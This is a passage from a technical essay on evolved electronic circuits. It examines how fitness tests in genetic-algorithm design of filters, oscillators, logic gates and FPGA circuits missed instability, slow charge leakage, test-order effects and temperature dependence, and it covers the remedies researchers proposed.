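For filters with transistors or op-amps, Parish therefore had to use the gain score. The target was a second-order Sallen-Key filter, a standard design with one op-amp, two resistors and two capacitors, again with a cutoff of 1,000 hertz. One series of runs evolved the filter from individual transistors, resistors and capacitors, using up to 64 parts. The other provided a complete op-amp as a ready-made part and allowed up to 16 parts. The goal was a score of 10 in both series, two and a half times looser than for the Chebyshev filter if the number of test frequencies was the same.

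| Run | Transistors: best score after 1,000 generations | Op-amps: generations needed | Op-amps: best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.52 | 18 | 7.65 |
| 2 | 17.09 | 12 | 9.78 |
| 3 | 19.16 | 10 | 8.39 |
| 4 | 23.51 | 12 | 7.19 |
| 5 | 11.50 | 19 | 9.98 |

No transistor run met the goal, but all five op-amp runs did within 19 generations, or fewer than 10,000 candidates. The five runs took about 3.3 hours in total. The best op-amp circuit looked nothing like the target. Its three op-amps were connected by positive and negative feedback loops in what Parish describes as a complex arrangement.

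Positive feedback can cause instability that a gain curve doesn't reveal, although some circuits that use it work well, such as the ordinary Sallen-Key filter, which has positive feedback through one of its capacitors. With op-amps, swapping two wires can be enough to cause the fault. In a voltage follower, the output connects back to the op-amp's inverting input so that the output copies the signal. If the op-amp's gain is A, the follower's gain is A/(A + 1). With the two inputs swapped, it is A/(A − 1). For A = 10,000, the gains are 0.9999 and 1.0001, a difference far too small to matter in Parish's score.

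The swapped version is useless in practice. If the op-amp's own gain falls to 1 at one megahertz, the correct follower has a pole near −6.3 million per second and the swapped one has a pole near +6.3 million. A microvolt of noise would grow to 10 volts in about 2.6 microseconds, and the output would stick at a supply limit. A simulation could easily fail to show this, because SPICE starts solving for the operating point with nearly all voltages at zero, which is very close to the unstable equilibrium. Scoring the phase up to 10,000 hertz would hardly help, since the two followers differ by only about one degree there.

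Parish reports no transient simulation or stability test for the evolved filters, so it is unknown whether any of them has such a fault. The best transistor circuit's phase came very close to the target's, although the score ignored phase. This makes an unstable pole unlikely near the cutoff frequency, but not at much higher frequencies. Parish also plots the op-amp circuit's phase but does not comment on it.

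Parish concludes that whatever a fitness function leaves out is "essentially left to chance" and that useful circuits will need to be scored on several objectives. Parish also warns that the search would then probably need more time and computing power, because small changes to an analog circuit often change its behavior a great deal, and each added requirement gives a random change another way to ruin a good candidate.

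### Oscillators accepted from an equation

Parish also suggested using poles to evolve oscillators, which are hard to score by simulation. Seven years earlier, Aggarwal's *Evolving Sinusoidal Oscillators Using Genetic Algorithms* had based a fitness function on the equation that determines the poles. Aggarwal wanted to find new circuits that produce a steady sine wave from one op-amp and a few resistors and capacitors.

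Simulation works badly here because an oscillator's topology produces a sine wave only if its component values are right. With random values, a perfectly good topology will usually give a constant voltage or a distorted wave, and the program would discard it. Aggarwal therefore used symbolic analysis, in which software derives a circuit's equations with letters in place of component values. An ideal op-amp has infinite gain and keeps its two inputs at the same voltage. Setting the difference between the inputs to zero gives the characteristic equation, which for a typical sine-wave oscillator has the form

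as² + bs + c = 0

The coefficients a, b and c are combinations of resistances and capacitances, and the solutions for s are the circuit's poles. If b is zero and a and c have the same sign, the poles are ±j√(c/a), which describe a steady oscillation at a frequency of √(c/a)/2π. If a and c have opposite signs, one pole is a positive real number, and the voltage grows in one direction without oscillating.

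A topology is thus an oscillator if some set of component values makes b zero and, with those same values, gives a and c the same sign. Aggarwal's program checked something weaker:

- b contains at least one positive and one negative term, so that it can be made zero;
- a and c each contain at least one term of the same sign.

A circuit that met both conditions scored 1, which ended the run. Failing one condition reduced the score to 0.75, and failing both reduced it to about 0.56. Equations of the wrong form scored lower still.

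With populations of 35, between 83 and 95 of every 100 runs ended in an accepted circuit. A random search through 10,000 circuits found three acceptable ones. Aggarwal compared the accepted circuits with known ones by hand and found all twelve minimal single-frequency designs that Bhattacharya and Darkani catalogued in 1984. Aggarwal also found two new designs with three capacitors and simulated them in SPICE at 63.66 kilohertz. Some accepted circuits were invalid because they contained loops attached to the rest of the circuit at only one point.

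Every accepted circuit scored exactly 1, so, as Aggarwal notes, the score does not show which oscillators are good. It could hardly have covered amplitude or distortion, because the amplifier's nonlinearity sets the amplitude and causes distortion, and the linear equation leaves it out. In that equation, with b equal to zero, a wave of any size continues forever at that size. A real oscillator starts with b slightly off zero so that the wave grows until the nonlinearity limits it.

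### An equation that passes the weak test

The weak test checks the two requirements separately, but a circuit has to meet both with the same component values. An invented equation, which need not belong to any real circuit, shows the gap:

C²R₁(R₁ − 2R₂)·s² + C(R₁ − R₂)·s + 1 = 0

When multiplied out, b contains +CR₁ and −CR₂. Since a contains the positive term C²R₁² and c is 1, the program would accept the equation.

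No choice of component values gives a steady sine wave, which requires *b* to be zero and *a* to be positive. For *b* to be zero, R₁ and R₂ must have the same value, R. Then *a* is −C²R², which is always negative, and the poles are ±1/(RC). With 10,000 ohms and 10 nanofarads, the voltage grows by a factor of 2.7 every 100 microseconds until it hits a limit, and it never swings back. For *a* to be positive, R₁ must be more than twice R₂, but then *b* is also positive and every disturbance dies away.

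Aggarwal acknowledged this weakness but defended the shortcut. In Bhattacharya and Darkani's exhaustive 1984 search of op-amp oscillators, the two requirements never interfered with each other, and Aggarwal argued that interference in other circuits generally just restricts the choice of component values. However, the search covered only minimal circuits with one op-amp and two capacitors, while the program was meant to extend to larger circuits and other devices, so the search gives only limited support for the shortcut.

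Aggarwal's own paper contains a circuit in which the requirements do interfere. It uses a newer device called a differential difference complementary current conveyor (DDCCC). It oscillates when R₂(C₁ + C₂) = 2C₂R₃, at a frequency of

f = 1 / (2π·√(C₁C₂·(R₁R₃ − R₂(R₁ + R₃))))

If the capacitors are equal, the condition makes R₂ equal to R₃, the inner bracket becomes −R₂², and no real frequency exists. But if C₁ is three times C₂, R₃ must be twice R₂, and the bracket is positive whenever R₁ is more than twice R₂. As the defense would predict, the circuit is an oscillator, but not with equal capacitors. Aggarwal had not simulated this circuit or the others that used newer devices, and said that nothing could be inferred about their stability.

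### Seven of fourteen

Kılınç, Jain and colleagues reported those simulations three years later in *Catalogue of Variable Frequency and Single-Resistance-Controlled Oscillators*. The paper presented 14 oscillators that Aggarwal's program had designed around a single DDCCC, a device that adds two input voltages and subtracts a third. The device holds another terminal at the resulting voltage and copies the current at that terminal to two outputs, one of them inverted. The search used an ideal model that followed these rules perfectly. For the tests, the group replaced it with a published transistor-level design and ran the circuits in PSPICE, a commercial version of SPICE. Oscillators 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 were stable, and the other seven were unstable.

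Kılınç and colleagues seem to use "unstable" to mean that a circuit did not sustain a steady oscillation, though they do not define the word. For an amplifier, it usually means almost the opposite, that the circuit oscillates when it should not. They write that all seven circuits oscillate with an ideal model of the device and that a better implementation "may give stable oscillations". They show no waveform from a failed circuit, so the failed circuits could have gone silent, stuck at a supply limit or produced an irregular wave.

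The problem was the assumption of an ideal device, not the weak acceptance test. The seven circuits could not have oscillated with an ideal device unless suitable component values existed, and the published formulas are consistent with this. The formulas for oscillators 11 to 14 contain a subtraction, as in the 2003 circuit, but in each case some component values satisfy both requirements.

Sine-wave oscillators are especially sensitive to that assumption because b in the equation s² + bs + ω₀² = 0 has to be zero, which requires positive and negative terms to cancel. If a small device error leaves b at 1 percent of ω₀ in the damping direction, the wave loses about 3 percent of its height each cycle, and only about 4 percent is left after 100 cycles. Adjusting a resistor can often correct such an error, but the group gives component values and a waveform only for oscillator 1, so it is unclear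 how much adjustment the failed circuits received.

All four circuits with a subtraction in their frequency formula failed. The subtraction may have contributed, because a small error in one of two nearly equal quantities has a large effect on their difference. If the quantities are 1.2 and 1.1, a 5 percent drop in the larger one shrinks the difference from 0.10 to 0.04. Subtraction can't explain every failure, since oscillators 4, 5 and 6 failed without any in their formulas. The group calculated how slightly inaccurate copying of voltages and currents would change each formula, but left out the device's speed limit and the resistance and capacitance at its terminals, which a transistor-level simulation includes.

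In their 2006 slides, *Automatic design of trustworthy sine-wave oscillators using genetic algorithms*, Aggarwal, Jain and colleagues defined a trustworthy circuit as one that people can analyze and that works either in SPICE with accurate device models or in an actual implementation. One of their later oscillators, based on a different device, meets this standard. They built it with an AD830 amplifier chip and report that it works. The seven unstable oscillators did not meet the standard with the device the group used. One of the seven, oscillator 6, needs only two resistors and two capacitors, while comparable designs need at least five such parts. The group labelled it "SPICE validated" on the slides and added in parentheses that it was unstable with the DDCCC implementation.

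The work won the $5,000 gold prize at the 2006 Humies, annual awards for evolutionary computation results that compete with human work. In the entry form, Kılınç and colleagues called the 14 designs "useful and mature for industrial use", citing rigorous simulations. They promoted oscillator 6 as the first of its type but did not mention that it and six others had been unstable, although the journal paper and the slides both reported this.

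## Logic gates tested at a single time scale

Unlike a DC sweep or a gain curve, a transient test measures how a circuit behaves over time, but only for as long as the test lasts. In the early 2000s, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) found that short tests could be a serious problem when evolving logic gates, the circuits that combine the 0s and 1s of digital electronics. A NAND gate, for example, has two inputs and outputs a 0 only when both are 1. JPL evolved its gates from individual transistors, whose voltages vary continuously, so a gate's output could be correct during a brief test and wrong soon afterward.

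### A thousand candidates a second

*Evolving circuits in seconds* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2002) describes SABLES, a stand-alone board that evolves circuits without a simulator. Each candidate circuit runs on a reconfigurable chip called a field-programmable transistor array (FPTA), while a signal processor runs the evolutionary algorithm. A run of about 100,000 tests takes tens to hundreds of seconds.

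Stoica (2005), in *Evolvable Hardware for Autonomous Systems*, describes a run in which SABLES evolved a half-wave rectifier, a circuit that passes one half of each wave and blocks the other. The test signal was a 2,000-hertz sine wave with an amplitude of 2 volts. With a population of 100, SABLES found a solution in generation 82, after 8,200 tests in about 8 seconds. Each candidate therefore had about a millisecond, or two cycles of the wave.

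A rectifier evolved at 2,000 hertz stopped working above 10,000 hertz. Every circuit has an upper frequency limit. More unusually, some of JPL's logic gates failed when the signals slowed down. According to the 2002 paper, a fitness function that omits the time scales of a gate's response can produce "overall unsatisfactory solutions".

### A NAND gate that works for microseconds

The clearest example is a simulated NAND gate that Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues described in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (2004). The gate gave the right outputs in its test, a SPICE transient analysis that lasted about 10 microseconds. When the group stretched the input signals over 100 seconds, ten million times longer, the outputs were wrong. The group had evolved several such circuits, and explained that they work only if "the inputs switch faster than charge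 is eliminated".

The paper doesn't trace the fault through this particular gate, but a textbook NAND gate with one transistor missing fails in the same way. The complete gate has four transistors. Two of them connect the output to the supply voltage, each when its own input is 0. The other two form a chain from the output to ground, which conducts only when both inputs are 1. Every combination of inputs thus connects the output to either the supply or ground. Without the transistor that responds to a 0 on the second input, one combination connects it to neither:

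| Inputs | Correct output | Output connects to | Voltage after 2.5 microseconds | Voltage after 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | supply | 3.3 V | 3.3 V |
| 0, 1 | 1 | supply | 3.3 V | 3.3 V |
| 1, 0 | 1 | nothing | 3.3 V | 0 V |
| 1, 1 | 0 | ground | 0 V | 0 V |

The output wire and whatever it drives have a small capacitance, which the supply charges to 3.3 volts during the first two steps. In the third step the supply connection opens, but the charge stays where it is and the output still reads as a 1. From then on the charge leaks away, and nothing replaces it. If the leakage path to ground has a resistance R and the capacitance is C, the voltage after a time t is

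V(t) = 3.3 · exp(−t/RC)

A capacitance of 1 picofarad and a leakage resistance of 10¹² ohms, the SPICE default across the junctions inside a transistor, give an RC time constant of one second. After 2.5 microseconds the output has dropped by about 8 microvolts, too little to affect the score from any reasonable fitness function. The output falls to 1.2 volts after one second and is effectively zero after 25 seconds.

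A DC sweep would have caught this fault because it measures the settled output, which is 0 volts in the third row. A DC sweep was not enough for the amplifiers and filters in the earlier sections, which needed a time-domain test.

JPL found that gates evolved using only slow test signals were slow, so Stoica and colleagues recommend scoring each candidate at both time scales. One way is to run two kinds of analysis. Another is to run a single transient analysis that lasts long enough to show where the output settles, with time steps short enough to show how quickly it switches. Either method takes more computing time. Next to the faulty responses, the paper plots correct ones at both time scales, presumably from a gate that evolved under the fuller test.

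### Charge left by the previous candidate

On a physical chip, a candidate can also benefit from charge left behind by an earlier circuit. Suppose one candidate charges a capacitance on the chip, and the software then loads a second candidate that connects this capacitance to the output but to little else. The second circuit starts with the right output voltage, and if its test ends before the voltage fades, it gets a good score that it would not have received after a different predecessor.

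This differs from the fault in the NAND gate, which charges its own output the same way every time. It also can't happen in an ordinary simulation, where each candidate starts from its own computed operating point.

Stoica shows a circuit whose output degrades over about one second. At a millisecond per candidate, SABLES could test a thousand circuits in that time. According to Stoica, evolution usually eliminates such temporary solutions after some generations. This is probably because a high-scoring candidate stays in the population and is tested again after a different circuit, without the leftover charge that helped it. The three-transistor NAND gate would pass each of these repeated tests, so they would not eliminate it. The 2002 paper concludes that a changed fitness function and additional testing can handle both problems.

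### Heidelberg's random test order

A group at Heidelberg University tried a less time-consuming remedy on its own FPTA, which has 256 programmable transistors. In *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits* (2002), Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel tried to evolve gates whose outputs settled to the correct values. They note that a true DC test on a physical chip would require an infinite wait before every reading. Their system took 512 readings of each candidate, at less than 15 microseconds per reading. Waiting one second before each reading would have lengthened a run of 250,000 candidates from about half an hour to four years.

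The researchers randomized the order of the test inputs rather than waiting longer. This kept a circuit from using the order to produce the right answers. They called the resulting circuits "quasi DC".

The order matters because an ordinary sweep is predictable. A NOR gate outputs a 1 only when both inputs are 0. If one input stays at 0 while the other rises from 0 to 5 volts in 64 steps, the correct output changes only once, so at almost every step the previous output is still correct. A circuit that holds its output on a capacitance can do well on this sweep. With the same 64 voltages in random order, the correct output changes at about half of the steps.

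The group ran evolution 90 times for each of five gates, using 25 of the chip's transistors. In the first 30 runs for each gate, one input stayed at each of eight voltages in turn while the other swept upward through 64. The next 30 used the same voltages in random order, and the last 30 also swapped the roles of the two inputs at random from one candidate to the next. Afterward, the group tested each winning circuit with upward sweeps, downward sweeps and random order, with the inputs in both roles, and repeated all six tests on a second chip. Each circuit had 13 results, including its original score.

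The group counted a gate as successful if its root-mean-square error stayed below 140 millivolts in all 13. This limit is fairly strict, since a single reading out of 512 that was wrong by the full 5 volts would produce an error of 221 millivolts. A successful gate therefore can't have been consistently wrong at any of the test points.

The 30 NOR circuits evolved on upward sweeps had a low average error on upward sweeps of the same input, but Langeheine and colleagues judged most of them useless in the other tests. The circuits evolved with a random test order and swapped inputs had nearly the same average error in all 12 later tests. Those evolved with a random order but no swapping worked better with the inputs in their original roles.

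The best circuit for each gate was the one whose worst result was lowest:

| Gate | Transistors in textbook version | Test order during evolution | Best circuit's error in an upward sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | 4 | sweep | 37 mV |
| NOR | 4 | random | 62 mV |
| AND | 6 | random, inputs swapped | 61 mV |
| OR | 6 | random | 82 mV |
| XOR | 10 | sweep | 470 mV |

The best NAND gate came from the runs with the predictable sweep, but it did well in every later test. The predictable sweep therefore didn't prevent evolution from finding a good gate, but it gave the same reward to gates that depended on the sweep's order. None of the runs produced a working XOR gate, which outputs a 1 when exactly one input is 1. Gates with more transistors in their textbook versions were generally harder to evolve.

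Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel (2003), in *Intrinsic Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using a CMOS FPTA Chip*, reported 100 runs for each of six gates, adding XNOR, the inverse of XOR. The runs produced good NAND and NOR gates quite often and good AND and OR gates considerably less often, but again found no perfect solution for XOR or XNOR. Most of the evolved circuits performed about equally well on a second chip.

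The 2003 paper concludes that random order is both necessary and sufficient to keep evolution from exploiting time dependencies in the test patterns. "Necessary" is a little too strong, given the NAND gate from the sweep runs, and "sufficient" applies only to the test sequence. Langeheine and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't rule out instabilities slower than the test. All 512 readings take about 8 milliseconds in total, so an output that drifts over several seconds would hardly change during the test.

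The later checks changed the order, the inputs and the chip, but Langeheine's group reports no check at a slower speed. It is unknown whether any of its gates would stop giving the right output if the inputs stayed constant for a minute. The group put the chip's useful frequency range at roughly 1,000 hertz to 10 megahertz. The lower limit came mainly from the 10-millisecond cap on testing each candidate, not from the transistors. The group planned to include dynamic behavior in later experiments and went on to evolve operational amplifiers, which a later section covers.

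### JPL's extra tests and its gate in silicon

The 2004 JPL paper covers test order more systematically. An OR gate outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0. JPL had evolved one using a test that went through the four input combinations once, starting with 0-0. The correct output rose at the second combination and stayed high, so the test never required the output to fall. When Stoica and colleagues later tested the gate with a fuller sequence, its output fell very slowly.

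The fuller sequence returns to 0-0 after each of the other combinations, which takes seven steps instead of four. For a NAND gate, the equivalent sequence returns to 1-1 each time. That would expose the three-transistor gate's fault within microseconds, because its output would stay at 0 instead of rising to 1 when the inputs changed from 1-1 to 1-0. A long test is still necessary because an output connected to a correct internal signal only through a capacitance can follow every change promptly and then drift away.

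Other recommendations concern the gate's connections. JPL had evolved an AND gate whose inputs led to the main current path of its transistors. It worked with a capacitor as its load, but its output level deteriorated when it drove a copy of itself. One remedy is to use a copy as the load during the test. Another is to connect inputs only to the transistors' control terminals, which draw almost no steady current. In JPL's experiments, this restriction made evolving gates that could drive one another almost ten times faster.

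Stoica and colleagues also suggest using a simplified transistor model for much of the search and checking the results with the manufacturer's full model. They consider it acceptable to test only the finished circuits for variations in supply voltage and temperature if that is quicker. Most, but not all, of their circuits passed such checks even though they had evolved under nominal conditions.

The group then used some of these techniques to evolve a gate for fabrication. It works as a NOR gate on a 1.8-volt supply and as a NAND gate on 3.3 volts. Stoica and colleagues wrote in a Humies entry that no available conventional design used the supply voltage to select the function. The evolved gate has six transistors, whereas separate NAND and NOR gates would need eight in total, plus a circuit to choose between them.

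The experiments typically used populations of 40 over 400 generations, or about 16,000 candidates. Inputs could connect only to control terminals. The fitness test included all the input changes that should change the output. The transient analysis lasted 1.5 seconds, which the group considered long enough to eliminate temporary solutions. After evolution, the group tested the gate with a copy of itself as the load and simulated it with the full transistor model.

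The load during evolution was 40 picofarads, and a capacitance this large makes the 1.5-second test less effective. With the leakage resistance assumed earlier, an unconnected output would take about 40 seconds to lose most of its charge and would lose less than 4 percent in 1.5 seconds. The test of all the input changes would still catch an output that stayed constant, but an output that followed each change through a capacitance might pass. Greater leakage would make the 1.5-second test more effective.

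JPL had the gate manufactured in a 0.5-micrometer process, and the measured outputs agreed very well with the simulation for all input sequences. Although the gate had evolved for signals of 1,000 hertz, it could also work at 1 megahertz with a 1-picofarad load, equivalent to about four similar gates. It passed tests at −20 and 200 °C and with the supply voltage 10 percent above or below nominal. The highest supply voltage tested for the NOR function was 1.98 volts, and the lowest for the NAND function was 2.97 volts. The gate must switch functions somewhere between the two, but the paper doesn't give the voltage.

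Stoica and colleagues describe this as the first silicon validation of an evolved circuit, meaning validation on a dedicated chip rather than a reconfigurable one. The result shows that a small evolved gate can work in silicon as its simulation predicted. The group did not evolve the same gate without the additional tests, so it isn't clear how much each test contributed. The paper also reports no test of the manufactured chip with inputs held constant for many seconds, the condition under which the earlier NAND gate had failed.

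## Circuits evolved at one temperature

A circuit's behavior also depends on its temperature. A simulator uses a set temperature, but a physical chip's temperature varies with the room's. In the best-known experiment in evolved hardware, the room stayed within about 5 °C of its average temperature. The winning circuit worked perfectly over that range and began to make mistakes outside it.

### Telling two tones apart with logic cells

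*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that distinguishes a 1,000-hertz square wave from a 10,000-hertz one. Its output should hold steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, evolved the circuit on a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Engineers normally use FPGAs for digital circuits. The smallest reconfigurable parts of an FPGA are logic cells, rather than single transistors as on the JPL and Heidelberg chips. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the XC6216's 4,096 cells. Each cell computes a logic function of signals from its four neighbors and can also pass signals through. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, describes each candidate circuit.

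A logic cell is a small group of transistors with very high gain. Its output normally sits at one of two extremes, and engineers can treat it as a 0 or a 1 as long as a clock gives every cell time to settle before its inputs change. Thompson supplied no clock and allowed any pattern of connections, including feedback loops, so the cells could act as fast analog amplifiers. He wanted to search where engineers don't. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesized in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods stay within constrained regions and leave most possible circuits unexplored.

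Gordon and Bentley explain in their survey *On Evolvable Hardware* that if a designer follows the timing rules, the manufacturer guarantees digital behavior over a stated range of conditions. The design can then be used on another chip or in a warmer room. Thompson's circuits had no clock, so they had no such guarantee.

The lack of a clock also made the task hard. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Thompson also ruled out using a resistor and capacitor outside the chip, which would have made the timing easy, so any timing had to come from the physical properties of the cells.

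To test a candidate, the equipment played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a random order that changed every time. An integrator added up the output voltage during each burst and produced a reading i. The score was

fitness = (1/10) · |k₁·Σi(1,000 Hz) − k₂·Σi(10,000 Hz)|

and higher was better. The constants were k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. Thompson chose them so that a circuit that simply passed its input to its output would score zero. With both constants at 1, the integrator's slightly different response to the two tones gave such circuits a small positive score, and evolution could not get past them, much as NASA's group feared that its amplifier runs might settle on a plain wire. An earlier score checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. It failed as well, apparently because it gave no credit for small improvements.

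Thompson also reset the chip before each test to remove any internal conditions left by the previous candidate. The population was 50 and the run lasted 5,000 generations. At five seconds per test, that makes about two weeks of testing.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 2,800 the only remaining defect was rapid glitching during one of the tones. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. On an oscilloscope, the final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

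About half of the 100 cells had no wired path to the output. Thompson then wrote a program that held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. This left 32 cells. A few of these also had no wired path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when the program held them constant. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbors through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

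### A light bulb and an open window

The chip's case was at 31.2 °C during evolution, give or take 5 degrees. At 31.2 °C, the final circuit gave a steady 0 volts for tones up to about 1,600 hertz and a steady 5 volts for tones above about 4,500 hertz, with rapid switching in between. The test frequencies, 1,042 and 10,416 hertz, were both well within the steady ranges.

Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit could still tell the tones apart most of the time, but its outputs were no longer steady. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10,000-hertz tone dropped to 0 volts on the hot chip, and the output for the 1,000-hertz tone jumped to 5 volts on the cold chip.

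These results imply that the frequency limits change a lot with temperature. The hot chip failed at 10,416 hertz, so its upper limit must have risen from 4,500 hertz to above 10,416, a factor of at least 2.3 in about 12 degrees. The cold chip failed at 1,042 hertz, so its lower limit must have fallen from 1,600 hertz to below 1,042, a factor of at least 1.5 in about 8 degrees. Both limits changed by at least 5 or 6 percent per degree. The delay of an ordinary logic gate changes by only a fraction of a percent per degree, so gate delays alone are an unlikely explanation. Leakage currents in silicon are a better candidate, since they roughly double every 10 degrees.

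The scoring used no simulator, so the temperature dependence cannot be a simulator artifact. Thompson's score measured the right quantity, unlike the 96-decibel amplifier's score, which did not measure bandwidth at all. A stray pulse to the wrong voltage changes the integrator's reading, so the circuit would have scored lower in the same test on a hot chip, but the evolutionary run never included one. Thompson pointed out that the circuit worked over the whole 10-degree range it was exposed to during evolution, and thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

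Moving the circuit had a similar effect. Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip, where the transistors were nominally identical. The score of the former best circuit fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations, about seven hours of testing, restored perfect behavior. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit again scored lower, but another member worked perfectly. Gordon and Bentley summarize these results by saying that the design was not portable, which is true of any single circuit, although the population adapted quickly.

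Other evolved circuits had the same weakness. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports oscillators evolved on FPGAs whose frequencies depended on the temperature and on the individual piece of silicon. They also met their target frequency only through aliasing, which happens when a test samples a signal too rarely. The oscillators actually ran at a harmonic, a whole-number multiple of the target frequency. For example, if the target is 10 hertz and the test reads the output 100 times a second, a 110-hertz wave completes one extra cycle between readings, so every reading matches that of a 10-hertz wave and the two get the same score.

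### How the circuit timed a pulse

In 1999 Thompson and a Sussex colleague, Paul Layzell, tried to find out how the tone discriminator worked. They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. It had three parts, labeled A, B and C, each with feedback loops.

The diagram showed that a high input stops the activity in parts A and B. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of its other input, and a chain of these gates breaks every loop in both parts within about 20 nanoseconds of the circuit's input going high. Part C is a loop that holds the output steady, so nothing should change until the circuit's input goes low again.

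Yet the circuit responds to how long the input was high, which is 500 microseconds for the slower tone and 50 for the faster one. Thompson and Layzell found that the output settles to the correct value within 200 nanoseconds after the input falls, even after a single pulse, a case never tested during evolution. Something on the chip must record the length of the pulse while none of the logic is switching.

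They looked for hidden activity in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time and saw no activity, although the extra wiring sometimes upset the circuit. They also built a small detector on the chip to catch glitches too short to see at the pin, and it caught none. PSPICE simulations with many different delays and stray capacitances never reproduced the circuit's behavior, and neither did a copy they built from separate chips.

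The evolutionary record was a better clue. The first ancestor that responded to frequency held its output low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

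In the final circuit, part A starts to oscillate in a similar way when the pulse ends. The first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation depend on the pulse's length, and B and C convert the difference into a steady output. The delays on the wires from A to B and C are critical, and all the cells with no path to the output lie on or next to these wires, which explains why disturbing those cells did harm. Thompson and Layzell did not identify what sets part A's starting condition, but they ruled out slow heating of the chip and guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. The strong temperature dependence fits that guess, because a leakage current that doubles every 10 degrees would charge or discharge such a capacitance about twice as fast.

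They also asked whether such a circuit would stay reliable over long periods. Some nonlinear circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, even though their surroundings haven't changed. As with the slow faults in logic gates, any practical fitness test would be too short to catch this. Thompson and Layzell argued that analysis can provide the evidence that testing can't. The loops in A and B return to a fixed state each time the input goes high, which happens at least 1,000 times a second with either tone. An irregularity in these loops has less than a millisecond to develop before the next reset, so they judged a long-term change in behavior highly unlikely.

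The argument is good, but the reset can't erase everything, because the circuit would then be unable to respond to the pulse's length. If the unknown effect also kept traces of earlier pulses, small errors might build up over many cycles. The single-pulse tests make this less likely, since the circuit judged a pulse correctly with as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side. The argument also covers only the circuit's own dynamics. Temperature changes and aging threaten its long-term behavior too, and resetting the logic doesn't counter either.

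### Scoring on five chips

In his 1996 paper, Thompson had already proposed to remedy this by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. A candidate would get a high score only if it worked under all these conditions. Evolution would take no longer, because the chips could run their tests at the same time.

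Gordon and Bentley describe a follow-up experiment on five chips. Thompson listed conditions that had affected the first circuit: temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing differences, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the position on the chip. The limits of these conditions formed an "operational envelope", and Thompson kept the five chips at its edges. The run started with the final population of the first experiment, scored under the new conditions, rather than with random circuits.

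A degree of robustness evolved in "four out of five cases". The survey doesn't say whether a case was an evolutionary run or one of the chips. It also doesn't give the envelope's temperature and voltage limits or say how the circuits behaved beyond them, so it leaves open whether they were robust there. The score didn't directly reward robustness outside the envelope.

Gordon and Bentley acknowledge that even inside the envelope, success at five extreme points doesn't guarantee success everywhere. They contrast the result with experiments by Julian Miller, in which evolving circuits on a sample of input cases did not lead to the same kind of generalization. The results probably differ because delays and currents change gradually with temperature, so good behavior at both ends is some evidence about the middle, whereas a logic function can have any value at an untested input.

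The experiment also had no parallel run under the old test, so it didn't separate the effect of the harder tests from that of the extra generations of evolution. Extra generations alone would probably not have produced robustness, since Thompson had already run the original population for about 1,000 generations after its last visible improvement.

According to Gordon and Bentley, some circuits from Stoica's group at JPL worked on the chip but failed in simulation, the reverse of the usual problem. The group responded with "mixtrinsic" evolution, which scores some candidates in each generation on hardware and the rest in a simulator, so that a circuit's descendants tend to survive only if they work in both. The group also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two, to find effects that the simulator leaves out.

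### A diode as a thermometer

A fitness score can also penalize or reward a change in output with temperature. Gordon and Bentley write that the circuits of Koza's group at Stanford evolved to operate at 27 °C, but in 1997 the group also evolved two kinds of circuit by simulating each candidate at several temperatures. These were a temperature sensor, whose output voltage has to follow the temperature, and a voltage reference, whose output has to stay the same as the temperature changes.

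A single silicon diode makes a decent thermometer but a poor voltage reference because its voltage changes with temperature. At constant current, the voltage across the diode falls by about 2 millivolts per degree, for example from 0.65 volts at 27 °C to about 0.50 volts at 100 °C.

Engineers build a better reference by adding a second voltage that rises with temperature. If two matched diodes carry currents in a ratio of ten to one, the difference between their voltages is (kT/q)·ln 10, where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and q is the charge of an electron. This difference grows by about 0.2 millivolts per degree. Multiplied by ten, it almost exactly cancels the fall of the first diode:

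| Temperature | One diode | Ten times the difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.704 V | 0.542 V | 1.246 V |
| 27 °C | 0.650 V | 0.596 V | 1.246 V |
| 100 °C | 0.504 V | 0.740 V | 1.244 V |

A fitness test at 27 °C alone would use only the middle row. At that temperature, a single diode with its voltage scaled to the target could match the target as well as the full circuit, with fewer parts. If the score also penalized each component, the diode would score higher. Adding the other two rows to the test reverses the result but requires two more simulations per candidate. If the goal were a temperature sensor, the diode would score higher on the same three rows.

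### An AND gate that turns into an OR gate

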